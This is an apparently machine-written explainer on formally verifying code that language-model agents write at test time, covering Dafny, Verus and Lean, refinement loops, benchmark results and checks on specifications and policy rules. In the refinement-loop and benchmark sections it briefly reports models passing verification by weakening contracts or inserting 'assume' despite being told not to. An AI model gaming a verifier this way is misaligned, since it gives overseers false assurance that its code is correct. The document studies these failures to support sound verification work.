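# Formal verification of programs that language-model agents write at test time

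## What is a program written at test time, and what does a formal verifier check?

Formal verification means proving, with a machine-checkable proof, that a program meets a written specification on every input. Engineers have mostly verified code that changes slowly. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) puts the effort of verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, at eleven person-years. By contrast, a language-model agent writes a program in seconds, runs it at once and may rewrite it a minute later.

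### Programs that agents write while they work

Test time is the period when a model is being used rather than trained. Test-time synthesis means writing new programs during that period, and agents write four main kinds.

Some agents write a policy, a rule that picks the next action from the current state. A policy is often stored in the weights of a neural network, but it can also be a program. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a policy is a deterministic Python function that takes the state of a game and a player's number and returns an action. A language model with frozen weights writes a new function each round, after reading the old source code and feedback on how it performed. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a coding agent such as Codex or Claude Code reads the source code of an environment, writes a control policy and revises it, with no human in the process.

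Other agents write workflows of tool calls. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes a feature that lets the model Claude write a Python script that calls outside tools as functions, with loops and conditions, and run it in a sealed container. For example, one script can look up the spending of 20 employees, compare it with their budgets, and return only the people over the limit. The intermediate results never enter the model's context, which saves tokens but means the script acts on them without the model seeing them first.

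An agent can also write a new version of itself, or a code world model, which is a program that simulates the agent's environment so that a planner can search in it. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that are revised in this way. A planner model writes the agent as a program that calls language models and tools, then rewrites it to score better.

Ordinary commercial code usually gets a colleague's review before release and then stays the same until the next release. Code written at test time doesn't get that review, and the checks that replace it are often limited. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* runs each new policy through a syntax parser, which blocks operations such as file and network access, and then through a 50-step trial to catch crashes. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) turns an agent's recorded on-screen actions into a program, runs it from a fresh start several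 times, and has two language-model judges assess each run. A "code healer" repairs the program after the first failed run. If no version passes within the allowed number of rounds, the system still returns the last one.

Older checking methods don't transfer easily to agents. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out that static analysis (examining a program without running it) needs a finite workflow fixed in advance, but most realistic agents plan as they go. It also warns against asking the model to criticise its own plan, since a model that produces an unsafe plan can also produce a justification for it. A proof doesn't depend on the model's opinion of its own work, but it does require a stated property to prove.

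### Contracts, and a refund

That something is a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do. For a single function it usually takes the form of a contract. Banerjee and colleagues write it like this:

$$\forall x.\ \Phi(x) \implies \Psi(x, f(x))$$

Here *f* is the program and *x* an input. Φ is the precondition, which must hold before the program runs, and Ψ is the postcondition, which must hold of the input and the result afterwards. The "for all" means that the contract covers every input, not just the finite list that a test suite checks. Because of the arrow, the contract holds automatically wherever Φ is false, so an agent could make any program "correct" by choosing a precondition that no input meets.

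Suppose an online shop uses a customer-service agent and requires, in ordinary language, that a refund never exceed what the customer paid and that it be zero after 30 days. Banerjee and colleagues cite earlier work in which unconstrained agents broke company policies, including those on refund eligibility, in 68–76% of interactions. Suppose the shop's agent writes the following method in Dafny, a programming language with built-in contracts.

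```dafny
datatype Order = Order(paid: nat, prices: seq<nat>, days: nat)

method Refund(o: Order) returns (r: nat)
  ensures r <= o.paid
  ensures o.days > 30 ==> r == 0
{
  r := 0;
  if o.days <= 30 {
    var i := 0;
    while i < |o.prices|
      invariant 0 <= i <= |o.prices|
    {
      r := r + o.prices[i];
      i := i + 1;
    }
  }
}
```

An order records the amount paid, the list prices of the returned goods, and the number of days since purchase. The two `ensures` lines are the postcondition. Dafny marks preconditions with `requires`, and this method has none because the type `nat` (whole numbers from zero up) already rules out negative prices and payments. The body adds up the prices if the customer returns the goods in time.

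The agent tests the program. A customer who paid 50 and returns goods priced 20 and 30 on day 10 gets 50. A customer who returns only the first item on day 30 gets 20. On day 31 the refund is zero. All of these tests pass, but none of them includes a voucher. A customer who used a voucher and paid 40 for the same two items would get 50 back, which is 10 more than the shop received.

### From code to formulas

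A verifier finds this fault even if nobody thinks of vouchers. Dafny's verifier first translates the method and its contract into Boogie, an intermediate language for verification, and then into logical formulas. It passes these to Z3, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which decides whether any values make a formula true. The formula can combine plain logic with theories such as arithmetic. To prove a claim, the verifier uses Z3 to search for values that make the claim false. If no such values exist, the claim holds for every input.

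A loop may run any number of times, so the verifier can't unroll every pass. It relies instead on loop invariants, which are statements that hold before the loop starts and at the end of every pass. After the loop, a variable that the loop changed could have any value the invariants allow. The only invariant in the listing concerns the counter `i`, so `r` could be any number, and the proof of `r <= o.paid` fails.

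The natural next move is to add `invariant r <= o.paid`. The verifier then has to show that a pass through the loop preserves it. Writing *p* for the price of the next item, the formula is

$$r \le \mathit{paid} \implies r + p \le \mathit{paid}$$

and this is false for *r* = 20, *p* = 30 and *paid* = 40. These are the voucher customer's numbers. The repair is to cap the running total:

```dafny
    while i < |o.prices|
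      invariant 0 <= i <= |o.prices|
      invariant r <= o.paid
    {
      r := r + o.prices[i];
      if r > o.paid { r := o.paid; }
      i := i + 1;
    }
```

The verifier can now complete the proof. Before the loop, *r* is zero, which cannot exceed a payment of type `nat`. Each pass replaces *r* with the smaller of *r* + *p* and *paid*, so *r* is still at most *paid*. The invariant therefore holds when the loop ends, and it is the same as the first `ensures` clause. The second clause requires no reasoning about the loop, because after day 30 the program skips the branch and *r* keeps its starting value. The verifier also proves that every list index stays in range.

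The verifier must also prove that the method terminates, since a method that never returns could satisfy any postcondition by default. To do this, it looks for a quantity that decreases on every pass and cannot decrease forever. Programmers can name this quantity in a `decreases` clause, but according to the Dafny tutorial, the tool automatically guesses B − A for a loop whose condition has the form A < B. Here, B − A is the number of items still to add.

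The verifier checks larger programs the same way, one method at a time. When another method calls `Refund`, the verifier checks that the caller has met any precondition, then uses only the contract of `Refund`, not its body. An agent can therefore rewrite the body without breaking the proofs of the methods that call `Refund`, as long as the contract does not change. The specifications do not slow the running program, because the compiler leaves them out of the executable, according to the Dafny reference manual.

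The verifier's report has three possible outcomes, and only "proved" is easy to interpret. "Failed" can mean that the code violates the contract, or that the code is fine but the solver can't show it. For example, the capped version of `Refund` without its new invariant fails with the same error as the buggy version. In *ALGOVERI*, a benchmark of verified algorithms, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore count a correct program as a failure if the model leaves out a loop invariant that the proof needs.

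The remaining outcome is a timeout. No solver can settle every formula of this kind. According to the verification guide for Dafny, products of two variables and heavy use of "for all" and "there exists" often cause trouble. If the shop refunded a variable percentage of a variable price, the solver would have to fall back on heuristics and might run until the time limit. A solver can also stop early and return "unknown", but neither result is evidence that the program is wrong.

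### Verus and Lean

Besides Dafny, research on verified code from language models mainly uses Verus and Lean. Verus checks programs in Rust, a language for low-level systems code, and like Dafny it relies on an SMT solver. Lean is both an interactive theorem prover and a programming language, and the author has to supply the proof.

Zhao and colleagues show one small task solved in Dafny, Verus and Lean. The program must find the position in a sorted list where a target value belongs. Everything to the left of that position must be smaller than the target, and everything from there on must be at least as large. The Dafny solution is a loop with three invariants and one extra assertion to help the solver. The Verus solution has much the same logic, plus explicit conversions between Rust's machine integers and mathematical integers. If a conversion is missing, verification fails even when the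 reasoning is right. In the Lean solution, the loop becomes a recursive function that takes as an argument a proof that all the earlier elements are smaller than the target, and each call has to build the proof for the next.

A stripped-down refund function shows the style. It takes the total price of the returned goods as a single number.

```lean
def refund (paid days total : Nat) : Nat :=
  if days ≤ 30 then min total paid else 0

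theorem refund_le_paid (paid days total : Nat) :
    refund paid days total ≤ paid := by
  unfold refund
  split
  · exact Nat.min_le_right total paid
  · exact Nat.zero_le paid
```

The lines after `by` are tactics, commands that build the proof. They expand the definition, split it into the cases "within 30 days" and "later", and prove each case with a named fact: the smaller of two numbers is at most the second, and zero is at most anything. Dafny's solver would find these steps on its own. Lean can also automate easy goals like these, but in harder proofs the author, human or model, must work out the steps.

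The extra work reduces the amount of software that must be trusted. According to the Lean reference manual, every tactic produces a proof term, which goes to a minimal kernel that only checks proof terms. A bug in a tactic can make a proof fail, but it can't make the kernel accept an invalid proof. A Dafny proof, by contrast, depends on the correctness of Z3, which Zhao and colleagues describe as a massive system with a known history of bugs.

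For agents there is a further catch. Lean's page on validating proofs| 

classes un-reviewed AI-generated proofs and programs as "malicious", along with code that sets out to trick the user. The label is a precaution, since Lean code can run arbitrary actions while it builds and can even change how the system reads a theorem. For such cases the manual recommends a tool called `comparator`. A person writes the theorem statement in a trusted file, the tool builds the candidate proof in a sandbox, and the kernel replays it outside. The tool then checks that the statement proved is the one in the trusted file.

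Researchers have begun to apply Lean to agents' plans as well as to the functions that agents write. *Lean4Agent* (2026) provides a library for modelling agent workflows in Lean and proving, under stated assumptions, that their steps are compatible.

### The refinement loop and its ancestor

Repairing `Refund` took three drafts: the original, one with a new invariant, and one with the cap. When a language model makes such repairs by itself, the cycle is called a refinement loop. The model proposes code, the verifier reports faults, the surrounding software pastes the report into the next prompt, and the model revises the code. Erfan and colleagues call this self-healing. Zhao and colleagues gave most of their models 15 rounds, with the compiler's error messages in each new prompt.

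What the model may edit matters because a loop whose only goal is acceptance by the verifier rewards a weaker contract as much as better code. The quickest way to make the first draft verify is to delete the line `ensures r <= o.paid`. The next quickest is to write `assume r <= o.paid` at the end of the method, because Dafny takes an assumed statement as true from that point on. Zhao and colleagues told the models not to change the specification or use `assume` or similar devices, but found that some exploited `assume` anyway.

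Using a checker's feedback to improve a program is an older idea than language models. In counterexample-guided synthesis, a search procedure proposes a program that works on a small set of example inputs. A verifier then looks for any input on which the program breaks its contract. If it finds one, that input joins the set, and the search must produce a program that handles the whole set. The cycle ends when the verifier finds no counterexample or the search runs out of candidates. In the refund example, the voucher order would join the set after the first round, so no later candidate could pay that customer 50.

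Banerjee and colleagues use a loop of this type in which a language model proposes programs and the Dafny verifier checks them, returning the paths through the program that it could not verify. A classical searcher cannot propose a program that fails an example already in the set, but a language model only has the earlier feedback in its prompt, so it may fix one clause while breaking another, or repeat a mistake from two rounds before. However, the model can use the plain-language description of the task, which classical methods ignore, and it can write programs far outside the small search spaces those methods need.

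Deductive synthesis is older still. Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze (2025), in *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation*, trace it to Cordell Green's work in 1969. The machine proves that a suitable output exists for every input and extracts the program from the proof, so no separate check is necessary. The size of the proof search held the method back, as did the need for a complete specification, which Arnania and colleagues observe is often at least as hard to write as the code.

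### What the proof settles

A verifier checks whether code meets its specification. If the final version of `Refund` verifies, it meets its specification for every order that the types allow, as long as the translator, the solver and the compiler are sound.

A proof doesn't show that all the parts of the agent's work agree with one another. The comment above the method might give the period as 14 days, and the agent might promise the customer 60 days in a message. The proof would succeed in either case, because Dafny discards comments before verification and the message is not part of the program.

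The proof also doesn't show that the specification matches the requirement. If the whole body of `Refund` were replaced with `r := 0`, it would still verify, because zero never exceeds the sum paid and is the correct refund after day 30. The shop would then refuse every refund. Dafny's tutorial makes the same point with a method for absolute values. If the contract requires only a result of at least zero, a method that always returns zero satisfies it. A stronger postcondition for `Refund`, such as one that states the exact amount due within 30 days, would rule out the zero-refund version, but somebody has to notice that it is missing because the verifier doesn't check for it. The requirement also leaves open whether the 30 days run from purchase or from delivery. The agent settled that when it defined `days`, perhaps without the shop knowing there was a choice.

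It therefore matters who wrote the contract. If the shop's staff wrote the two `ensures` lines, the proof shows that the agent's code meets a standard the agent didn't write. If the agent wrote them along with the code, the proof shows only that two pieces of the agent's output agree, and both may rest on the same misreading of what the shop wanted.

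## How often can language models write code that comes with a machine-checked proof?

How much the model has to write also depends on who writes the contract, and published success rates mix three kinds of task. In a proof-only version of the refund example, the model receives the capped version of `Refund` with its two `ensures` lines and supplies whatever the proof still needs, here the invariant `r <= o.paid`. In vericoding, it receives only the `ensures` lines and writes the body and the proof. In an end-to-end task, it receives the shop's rule in English and writes the contract as well. All three can be described as "AI writes verified code", but the best rates researchers reported in 2026 range from under 7% to 100%.

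### Vericoding: the specification is given

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the word "vericoding" and contrasts it with "vibe coding", where a model writes code from a plain description without a proof. The benchmark, released in September 2025, contains 12,504 formal specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. The problems come from older verification benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of numerical libraries, and language models translated many of them from one system to another. For most tasks, a model had five attempts and saw the verifier's error messages between them. It could rewrite its code to make the proof easier. A filter rejected solutions that used known cheats, such as Lean's `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof.

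The success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The abstract reports these rates for "off-the-shelf LLMs", which included GPT and Claude models, but doesn't link any rate to a specific model. The rates are best treated as a baseline for 2025.

Some of the gap arises because Lean leaves more of the proof to the model than Dafny does, and Verus adds Rust's memory rules and number types. The rest may come from differences in the problems, since 4,006 of the 6,368 Lean tasks that passed the quality checks came from a collection with no Dafny or Verus version. Zhao and colleagues object that a "success" may be a proof of full correctness in one language but only a proof that array indices stay in range in another. They also think that easy tasks inflated the success rates.

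Their own benchmark, ALGOVERI (February 2026), removes the mismatch by using equivalent contracts in all three systems for 77 textbook algorithms, such as heaps, shortest paths and red-black trees. In the table, the percentage before each arrow is the share of programs that the verifier accepted. The percentage after it excludes those that a language-model judge then rejected.

| Model | Budget per task | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
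|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 8 rounds | 49.4 → 42.9 | 14.3 → 11.7 | 23.4 → 11.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15 rounds | 55.8 → 40.3 | 26.0 → 24.7 | 9.1 → 7.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 rounds | 41.6 → 30.5 | 7.8 → 6.5 | 5.2 → 5.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 runs of 15 rounds | 44.2 → 28.6 | 13.0 → 10.4 | 26.0 → 14.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 runs of 15 rounds | 32.5 → 29.9 | 13.0 → 13.0 | 6.5 → 6.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 10 runs of 15 rounds | 35.1 → 33.8 | 11.7 → 10.4 | 5.2 → 5.2 |
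| Devstral-2-123B | 10 runs of 15 rounds | 33.8 → 18.2 | 14.3 → 13.0 | 6.5 → 6.5 |

The judge is needed because bubble sort and merge sort can both satisfy the same sorting contract. Some of the programs it rejected were cheats, but others were legitimate and just simpler than the task asked for, such as a union-find structure (which tracks which items belong to the same group) without the shortcut that makes it fast. Those simpler programs would satisfy a user who only wants right answers, so the useful rate for that user lies between the two numbers.

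Every model did best in Dafny. The order of Verus and Lean varied by model. Gemini 3 Flash did much better in Verus, while GPT-5.3 Codex got more programs past Lean's checker than past Verus, though the two languages tied after the judge's review. The models also failed differently in each language. In Dafny they could usually write valid code and spend their repair rounds on the logic, and Gemini's pass rate nearly tripled between its first draft and round 15. In Verus they often got stuck trying to write code that parses. In Lean they searched for the right proof steps and sometimes made up lemmas. Lean may also have been at a disadvantage, since Zhao and colleagues concede that contracts matched across three systems can look unnatural in Lean.

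### End to end: the model writes the specification too

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,006 problems from LeetCode and Codeforces, two websites for programming exercises and contests. Each problem has a plain-language description, an expert-reviewed specification, Rust code that the website's judge accepted, a Verus proof and two sets of tests. The median problem needs 33 lines of code and 94 lines of proof. Because these parts are separate, Xie and colleagues could test each skill alone and then all of them together.

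In the end-to-end task, the model sees only the description. It succeeds if its code passes the tests, Verus accepts the proof with cheats such as `assume` disabled, and, unusually, the specification is right. This means the model's precondition must be logically equivalent to the experts' version, and its postcondition must accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. A tool called Post2Exe mostly checks the postcondition by running it as a program.

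The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on its first attempt. For the "proof only" column, Xie and colleagues supplied the reference specification and code.

| Model | Specification only | Code only | Proof only | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.16 | 97.51 | 13.82 | 6.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.56 | 94.14 | 12.92 | 3.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.24 | 95.43 | 12.52 | 3.58 |
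| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.30 | 93.84 | 13.52 | 3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 7.85 | 83.90 | 6.36 | 1.49 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.66 | 53.08 | 6.16 | 1.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12.13 | 92.05 | 5.47 | 1.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.74 | 82.21 | 6.36 | 1.19 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 3.68 | 43.34 | 5.27 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0.40 | 82.50 | 4.57 | 0.20 |

Multiplying GPT-5.5's three separate success rates gives 7.7%, close to its end-to-end rate of 6.76%, which is roughly what one would expect if the three steps were independent. Requiring the model to write the specification as well as the proof halves GPT-5.5's success rate compared with proof alone, and cuts Claude Opus 4.7's by more than two thirds.

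Skill at programming carries over only loosely to specifications. Qwen 3.6 solved 82.5% of the problems in code but wrote a correct specification for only 0.4% of them. The models also struggled to read specifications. When Xie and colleagues replaced the English description with the reference specification, GPT-5.5's success rate at coding fell from 97.51% to 77.44%. A common mistake was copying the types `int` and `nat` into executable code, when Verus allows them only in specifications and proofs. Xie and colleagues suspect the cause is the training data, which has plenty of English problems with solutions but few specifications paired with code.

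These results all come from single attempts, without the refinement loop that an agent would normally have. On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5's proof-only rate rose from 14.5% after one round of repair to 48.5% after ten. Ten independent attempts without error messages reached only 20.5%, so most of the gain came from the verifier's feedback. Even with that gain, proof looked like the main obstacle in May 2026.

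### Proof only: the code already exists

Within five months, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems in a Lean version of the benchmark's proof-only task. The paper used a slightly earlier release of the benchmark, with 1,007 problems. Its tool, Rust-Prover, restates each problem's Verus specification, translates it and the Rust code into Lean, and turns them into one or more theorems. An agent then has three hours and 40 official checks to prove each theorem, and may not change the statement or the code. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792.

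One of the problems is to reverse the digits of an integer and return zero if the result doesn't fit in 32 bits. The program takes digits off the old number one at a time and appends them to the new one. Its proof needs an invariant that links the partly reversed number to the final answer. The invariant Opus 5.5 found is that, at every point in the loop, starting from the digits already moved and applying the specification's definition of reversal to the remaining digits gives the required answer. The proof is 150 lines of Lean and took about two minutes and three official checks.

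Comparing 100% with GPT-5.5's 13.82% would be unfair, because the Opus agents had the English description, worked examples and access to other finished proofs, and could run Lean as often as they liked between official checks. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore ran the original Verus task, with ten rounds per problem, on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. Opus 5.5 proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 in total. Those 50 should be harder than average, so the improvement over GPT-5.5's 48.5% is large. Memorization could explain some of it, because the Verus proofs had been public since May and Opus 5.5 is a newer model. Memorization is less likely to explain the Lean result, since no Lean proofs of these theorems existed.

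The result also does not depend on one expensive model. On a sample of ten theorems, GPT-6.1 Sol proved all ten at every effort setting for about $0.40 each, and Claude Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at medium effort and above. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none.

The translation is the weaker point, because a proof in Lean applies only to the Lean version of the problem, which may not match the original. The benchmark's tests confirmed 658 of the 1,007 restated specifications. Reviewers checked the rest, but for two groups totaling 178 specifications, they looked at only a sample of 20 from each and found no errors.

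Agents have also proved facts about much larger programs. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a proof about xv6, a small teaching operating system, down to the bytes of its compiled kernel. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and the agents' proof has about 1.6 million lines in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. Rocq checks the proof, so nobody has to read it, but the proof rests on a formal model of the RISC-V processor that Rocq assumes is correct. The project found a bug in that model, which Rocq could not have detected, along with 11 bugs in xv6 itself.

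### The 123 libraries

The best-known result of this kind appeared on 22 October 2026 in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. In it, the company's Frontier Red Team and the formal-methods company Theorem describe how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. This was a proof-only task, since the libraries and, in a sense, the specifications already existed.

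All 123 libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs open-source software on generated inputs to try to make it crash. Each library has one or more harnesses, small programs that pass an input to the library. A fuzzer runs a harness on many inputs. Claude had to prove that the harness doesn't fail on any input up to a size limit. *Pre-QED* (2026) calls the project OSS-Verify and explains that nobody wrote a separate specification, because the harness defines what counts as correct.

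The proofs cover 239 such entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They establish that each program exits normally on inputs under 64 MB, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. For many libraries that is a modest claim, since a library could satisfy it and still return wrong answers. Some harnesses check more, such as by compressing data, decompressing it and comparing the result with the original, and the proof then covers that round trip too.

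The proofs also don't cover functions that no harness calls, and *Pre-QED* doubts that fuzz harnesses are a good fit for verification. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on the news site OpenNET, lists problems with threads, dynamic linking and misbehaving hardware as further gaps. The theorems assume that the formal models of the RISC-V processor and of Linux match the real ones.

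The main drawback is the size of the proofs. They total about 180 million lines of Rocq, or roughly 600,000 for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions, which is more than 30 lines of proof per instruction. *Pre-QED* lists the number of tokens needed to generate proofs first among the things the approach has to improve. However, OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

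One side project came closer to what agents do at test time. Claude wrote a new interpreter in Rust for part of the Python language, with a Verus proof that it follows the semantics of CPython, the standard interpreter. The team then ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both interpreters, and their results agreed on 99.95% of them. Despite the proof, the interpreters differed on about 850 programs, all known edge cases.

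### The task at test time

An agent that writes a control policy or a tool-calling script usually starts from a request in ordinary language, so its task is end-to-end, the kind with the lowest success rates. If the operator has already written the contract, as the shop's staff might for refunds, the task is reduced to vericoding. The agent faces a proof-only task, where the results of late 2026 are strongest, only when it is given both finished code and a specification.

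Those results do help with the end-to-end task, which requires proof. If GPT-5.5 could prove everything, its end-to-end success rate would rise from under 7% to about 56%, the product of its other two rates, and wrong specifications would cause nearly all the remaining failures. Newer models may well write better specifications than GPT-5.5, but Serbanuta and colleagues tested only proof. They say they don't yet know how far their result applies to customers' code, where the specifications have to be written from scratch. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that proofs are now so easy to produce that the bottleneck has already moved to specification and modelling. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells specification and modelling work, but the VeriContest results also support their argument.

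An agent's everyday programs are probably simpler than contest problems, which should make both the code and the proof easier to write. But the requests are vaguer than contest problems, which define their input limits and expected output precisely. The shop, for example, never said when its 30 days begin. VeriContest could also count GPT-5.5's wrong specifications as failures only because experts had already written correct ones, which an agent at work doesn't have.

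## How is a newly written program or policy checked for internal consistency?

An agent without an expert specification to compare with its own can still check its work for internal consistency, meaning whether the code, contracts, policy rules and comments agree with one another. The weakest checks catch programs that make no sense under any interpretation, while the strongest compare the code with both its contract and its plain-language description.

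### Types and termination

A type checker rejects a program that adds a price to a date or passes a function an argument it doesn't take. It needs no contract and finishes almost at once.

Simple consistency checks can find many defects in rules written by a language model. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model turn company policies into rules that allow or block an agent's tool calls. They compared each rule with the list of tools and their arguments, plus two small hand-made tables, without using a solver or a second model. On the airline policy from τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, 29 of 79 candidate rules were defective (37%). On the retail policy, 7 of 53 were (13%). Nine of the defective rules read an argument that the guarded tool doesn't have, which would have blocked the tool permanently. None of the defects was an invented tool name, so a search for hallucinated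 tool names would have missed them all.

Verifiers check termination along with types because a definition that never finishes can make the logic inconsistent. If a verifier accepted a function defined by *f*(*n*) = *f*(*n*) + 1, subtracting *f*(*n*) from both sides would give 0 = 1, from which any statement follows. Dafny and Lean therefore require a termination proof for any function whose definition a proof may unfold.

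### Can the precondition ever hold?

A contradiction does the same damage inside a precondition. Suppose the shop adds a rule that customers who return faulty goods get back everything they paid, and keeps its rule that the refund is zero after 30 days. The agent adds a true-or-false field called `faulty` to each order and writes a method for late returns of faulty goods. Another part of the program works out the amount `due`, and the agent copies both rules about that amount into the preconditions:

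```dafny
method PayLateFaulty(o: Order, due: nat) returns (r: nat)
  requires o.faulty && o.days > 30 && o.paid > 0
  requires o.faulty ==> due == o.paid
  requires o.days > 30 ==> due == 0
  ensures r == 1000000
{
  r := 7;
}
```

The contract promises a refund of a million, the body pays 7, and Dafny accepts the method. Because the goods are faulty, `due` equals the payment, which is more than zero. Because the return is late, `due` is also zero. No input meets all of these conditions. A counterexample would have to meet the precondition Φ and break the postcondition Ψ:

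$$\exists x.\ \Phi(x) \land \neg \Psi(x, f(x))$$

If no *x* satisfies Φ, then no *x* satisfies the whole formula, so the verifier reports success whatever Ψ and *f* are. This is an extreme case of a vacuous proof, a proof that is valid but gives the user no useful information.

One extra query prevents it. Before attempting the proof, the agent asks the solver whether Φ can be satisfied at all:

$$\exists x.\ \Phi(x)$$

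If no input can satisfy a method's precondition, its contract guarantees nothing. Dafny would raise an error if a verified method called `PayLateFaulty`, because the caller couldn't establish the precondition. But the first method an agent runs usually has no verified caller, and the compiler leaves out the specification, so `PayLateFaulty` would run and pay 7.

Rules for tool calls can contain the same mistake. In Yu and colleagues' retail policy, the clause "authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. This included the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could get past the rule. Exempting the lookup tools fixed it. A larger model made a similar mistake on the airline policy by requiring authentication before any of the 14 tools could run, although the airline has no authentication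 tool.

### Do two rules conflict?

The shop's two rules also cause trouble as postconditions, where they say what the refund must be:

```dafny
  ensures o.faulty ==> r == o.paid
  ensures o.days > 30 ==> r == 0
```

The obvious query is whether some order and some refund satisfy both lines. They do, for example when the goods are not faulty and come back on day 10. The solver therefore answers "satisfiable" and the conflict stays hidden. The query has to be whether some order leaves *no* acceptable refund:

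$$\exists o\ \forall r.\ \neg\big[(\mathit{faulty} \Rightarrow r = \mathit{paid}) \land (\mathit{days} > 30 \Rightarrow r = 0)\big]$$

Here *faulty*, *paid* and *days* are the fields of order *o*. For these rules the formula reduces to *faulty* ∧ *days* > 30 ∧ *paid* > 0. A solver might find an order where the goods are faulty, *days* is 31 and *paid* is 1. One rule requires a refund of 1 for this order, and the other requires a refund of 0. The agent can show the shop the order and ask which rule should take precedence.

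If nobody runs this query, the contradiction can be mistaken for a bug in the code. No method body can satisfy both lines, so every draft fails with an error message that looks just like the one for a bug. The model may use up its refinement rounds rewriting code that isn't the problem. It may also add a precondition that excludes late returns of faulty goods, and the method then verifies even though nobody has decided what those customers should get.

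*FCP* (Shashank, 2026) extends the definition to sequences, because some rules compare one call with another. A conflict is then a series of inputs for which every possible series of outputs breaks some rule. In one test task, an online checkout must give free shipping on orders of $50 or more, and adding items must never lower the total. A $49.99 cart costs $54.98 with shipping, while a $50.00 cart costs $50.00. Each total is allowed on its own, but together they break the second rule. The search found this pair in 17 to 65 seconds, before any code existed.

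A second test used a returns assistant with seven tools and eleven rules. In 0.18 seconds, the search found that the assistant cannot follow all the rules if a customer presses "Talk to a human" in the first turn. One rule requires it to hand the customer over immediately, and another requires it to ask whether there is anything else before ending the conversation.

Any conflict that such a search finds is real, at least for the formal version of the rules, but the search can miss conflicts. Shashank also tried a simpler check, which looks at the situations that trigger each rule, and it missed the planted conflict in the checkout task. Yu and colleagues' deadlock check looks at one rule at a time, so it misses cases where two rules each block the tool needed to satisfy the other. *MANTRA* (2026), which generates compliance tests for agents, uses the solver Z3 to search tool-call sequences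 up to a fixed length for one on which its checks and its model of the tools disagree.

Some policy languages resolve conflicts between rules automatically, which can hide them. In Cedar, an open-source access-control language from Amazon Web Services, a rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that permits it. If the shop wrote one rule permitting a refund and another forbidding it, Cedar would refuse the refund and the shop might never learn that its rules conflicted. *AutoCedar* (2026) sends such a conflict back for review instead. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, use Cedar's analysis tools to flag contradictory and vacuous policies, and a language-model judge then compares the policies with the original text. *interwhen* (2026) has a model write policy checkers in Lean and prove them against a specification, but a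 person must still make sure that no rules conflict.

### Do the code, contract and description agree?

A contract can be satisfiable and free of conflicts but still too weak, like the one the zero-refund program met. To catch this, *Clover* (Sun, Sheng et al., 2024) compares the code, the contract and a plain-language description of what the program does with one another. The work dates from 2023 and used GPT-4 with Dafny, so its success rates are out of date, but the method is still instructive.

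One of the six checks is an ordinary proof that the code meets the contract. In each of the other five, the system gives the model only one part, has it rebuild another from that part, and compares the result with the original. The last column gives the number of correct programs, out of 60, that passed when each check ran once.

| Starting part | Part to check or rebuild | Comparison | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
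| Code | Contract | Dafny proves that the code meets it | 60 |
| Contract | Code | Same outputs on five test inputs | 53 |
| Description | Contract | Dafny proves the two contracts equivalent | 51 |
| Contract | Description | GPT-4 compares the texts | 60 |
| Description | Code | Same outputs on five test inputs | 49 |
| Code | Description | GPT-4 compares the texts | 58 |

The capped version of `Refund` would probably fail the contract-to-code check. A model given only the contract could write the zero-refund program, and its different answer on day 10 would show that the contract is too weak. The method therefore suits only programs whose contract and description determine a single output for every input.

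Sun and colleagues tested Clover on 60 textbook programs, each with four incorrect variants that Dafny's verifier accepted. Clover accepted a program only if it passed all six checks. It accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs when each check ran once, and 52 when each check could run ten times and had to succeed only once. It accepted none of the 240 incorrect variants. Many of the wrongly rejected programs failed because GPT-4 wrote invalid Dafny, which newer models do less often. Clover also rejected nine of 33 suitable programs from another dataset, and six of those nine were faulty. Five had a description that contradicted the precondition, and the sixth had a trivial postcondition.

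The checks that use Dafny to compare contracts caught many of the incorrect variants. Rebuilding the contract from the description exposed 221 of the 240 in a single run. GPT-4's comparisons of two descriptions were less effective because it often overlooked details that appeared in only one of them.

*VeriEquivBench* (2025) compares code and contract more formally than earlier work did. It scores whether the two are equivalent, then checks separately whether they match the original request. Of three models tested, Claude 4 Sonnet wrote syntactically correct Dafny most often (73.79% of the time), but all three did poorly at producing code that verified.

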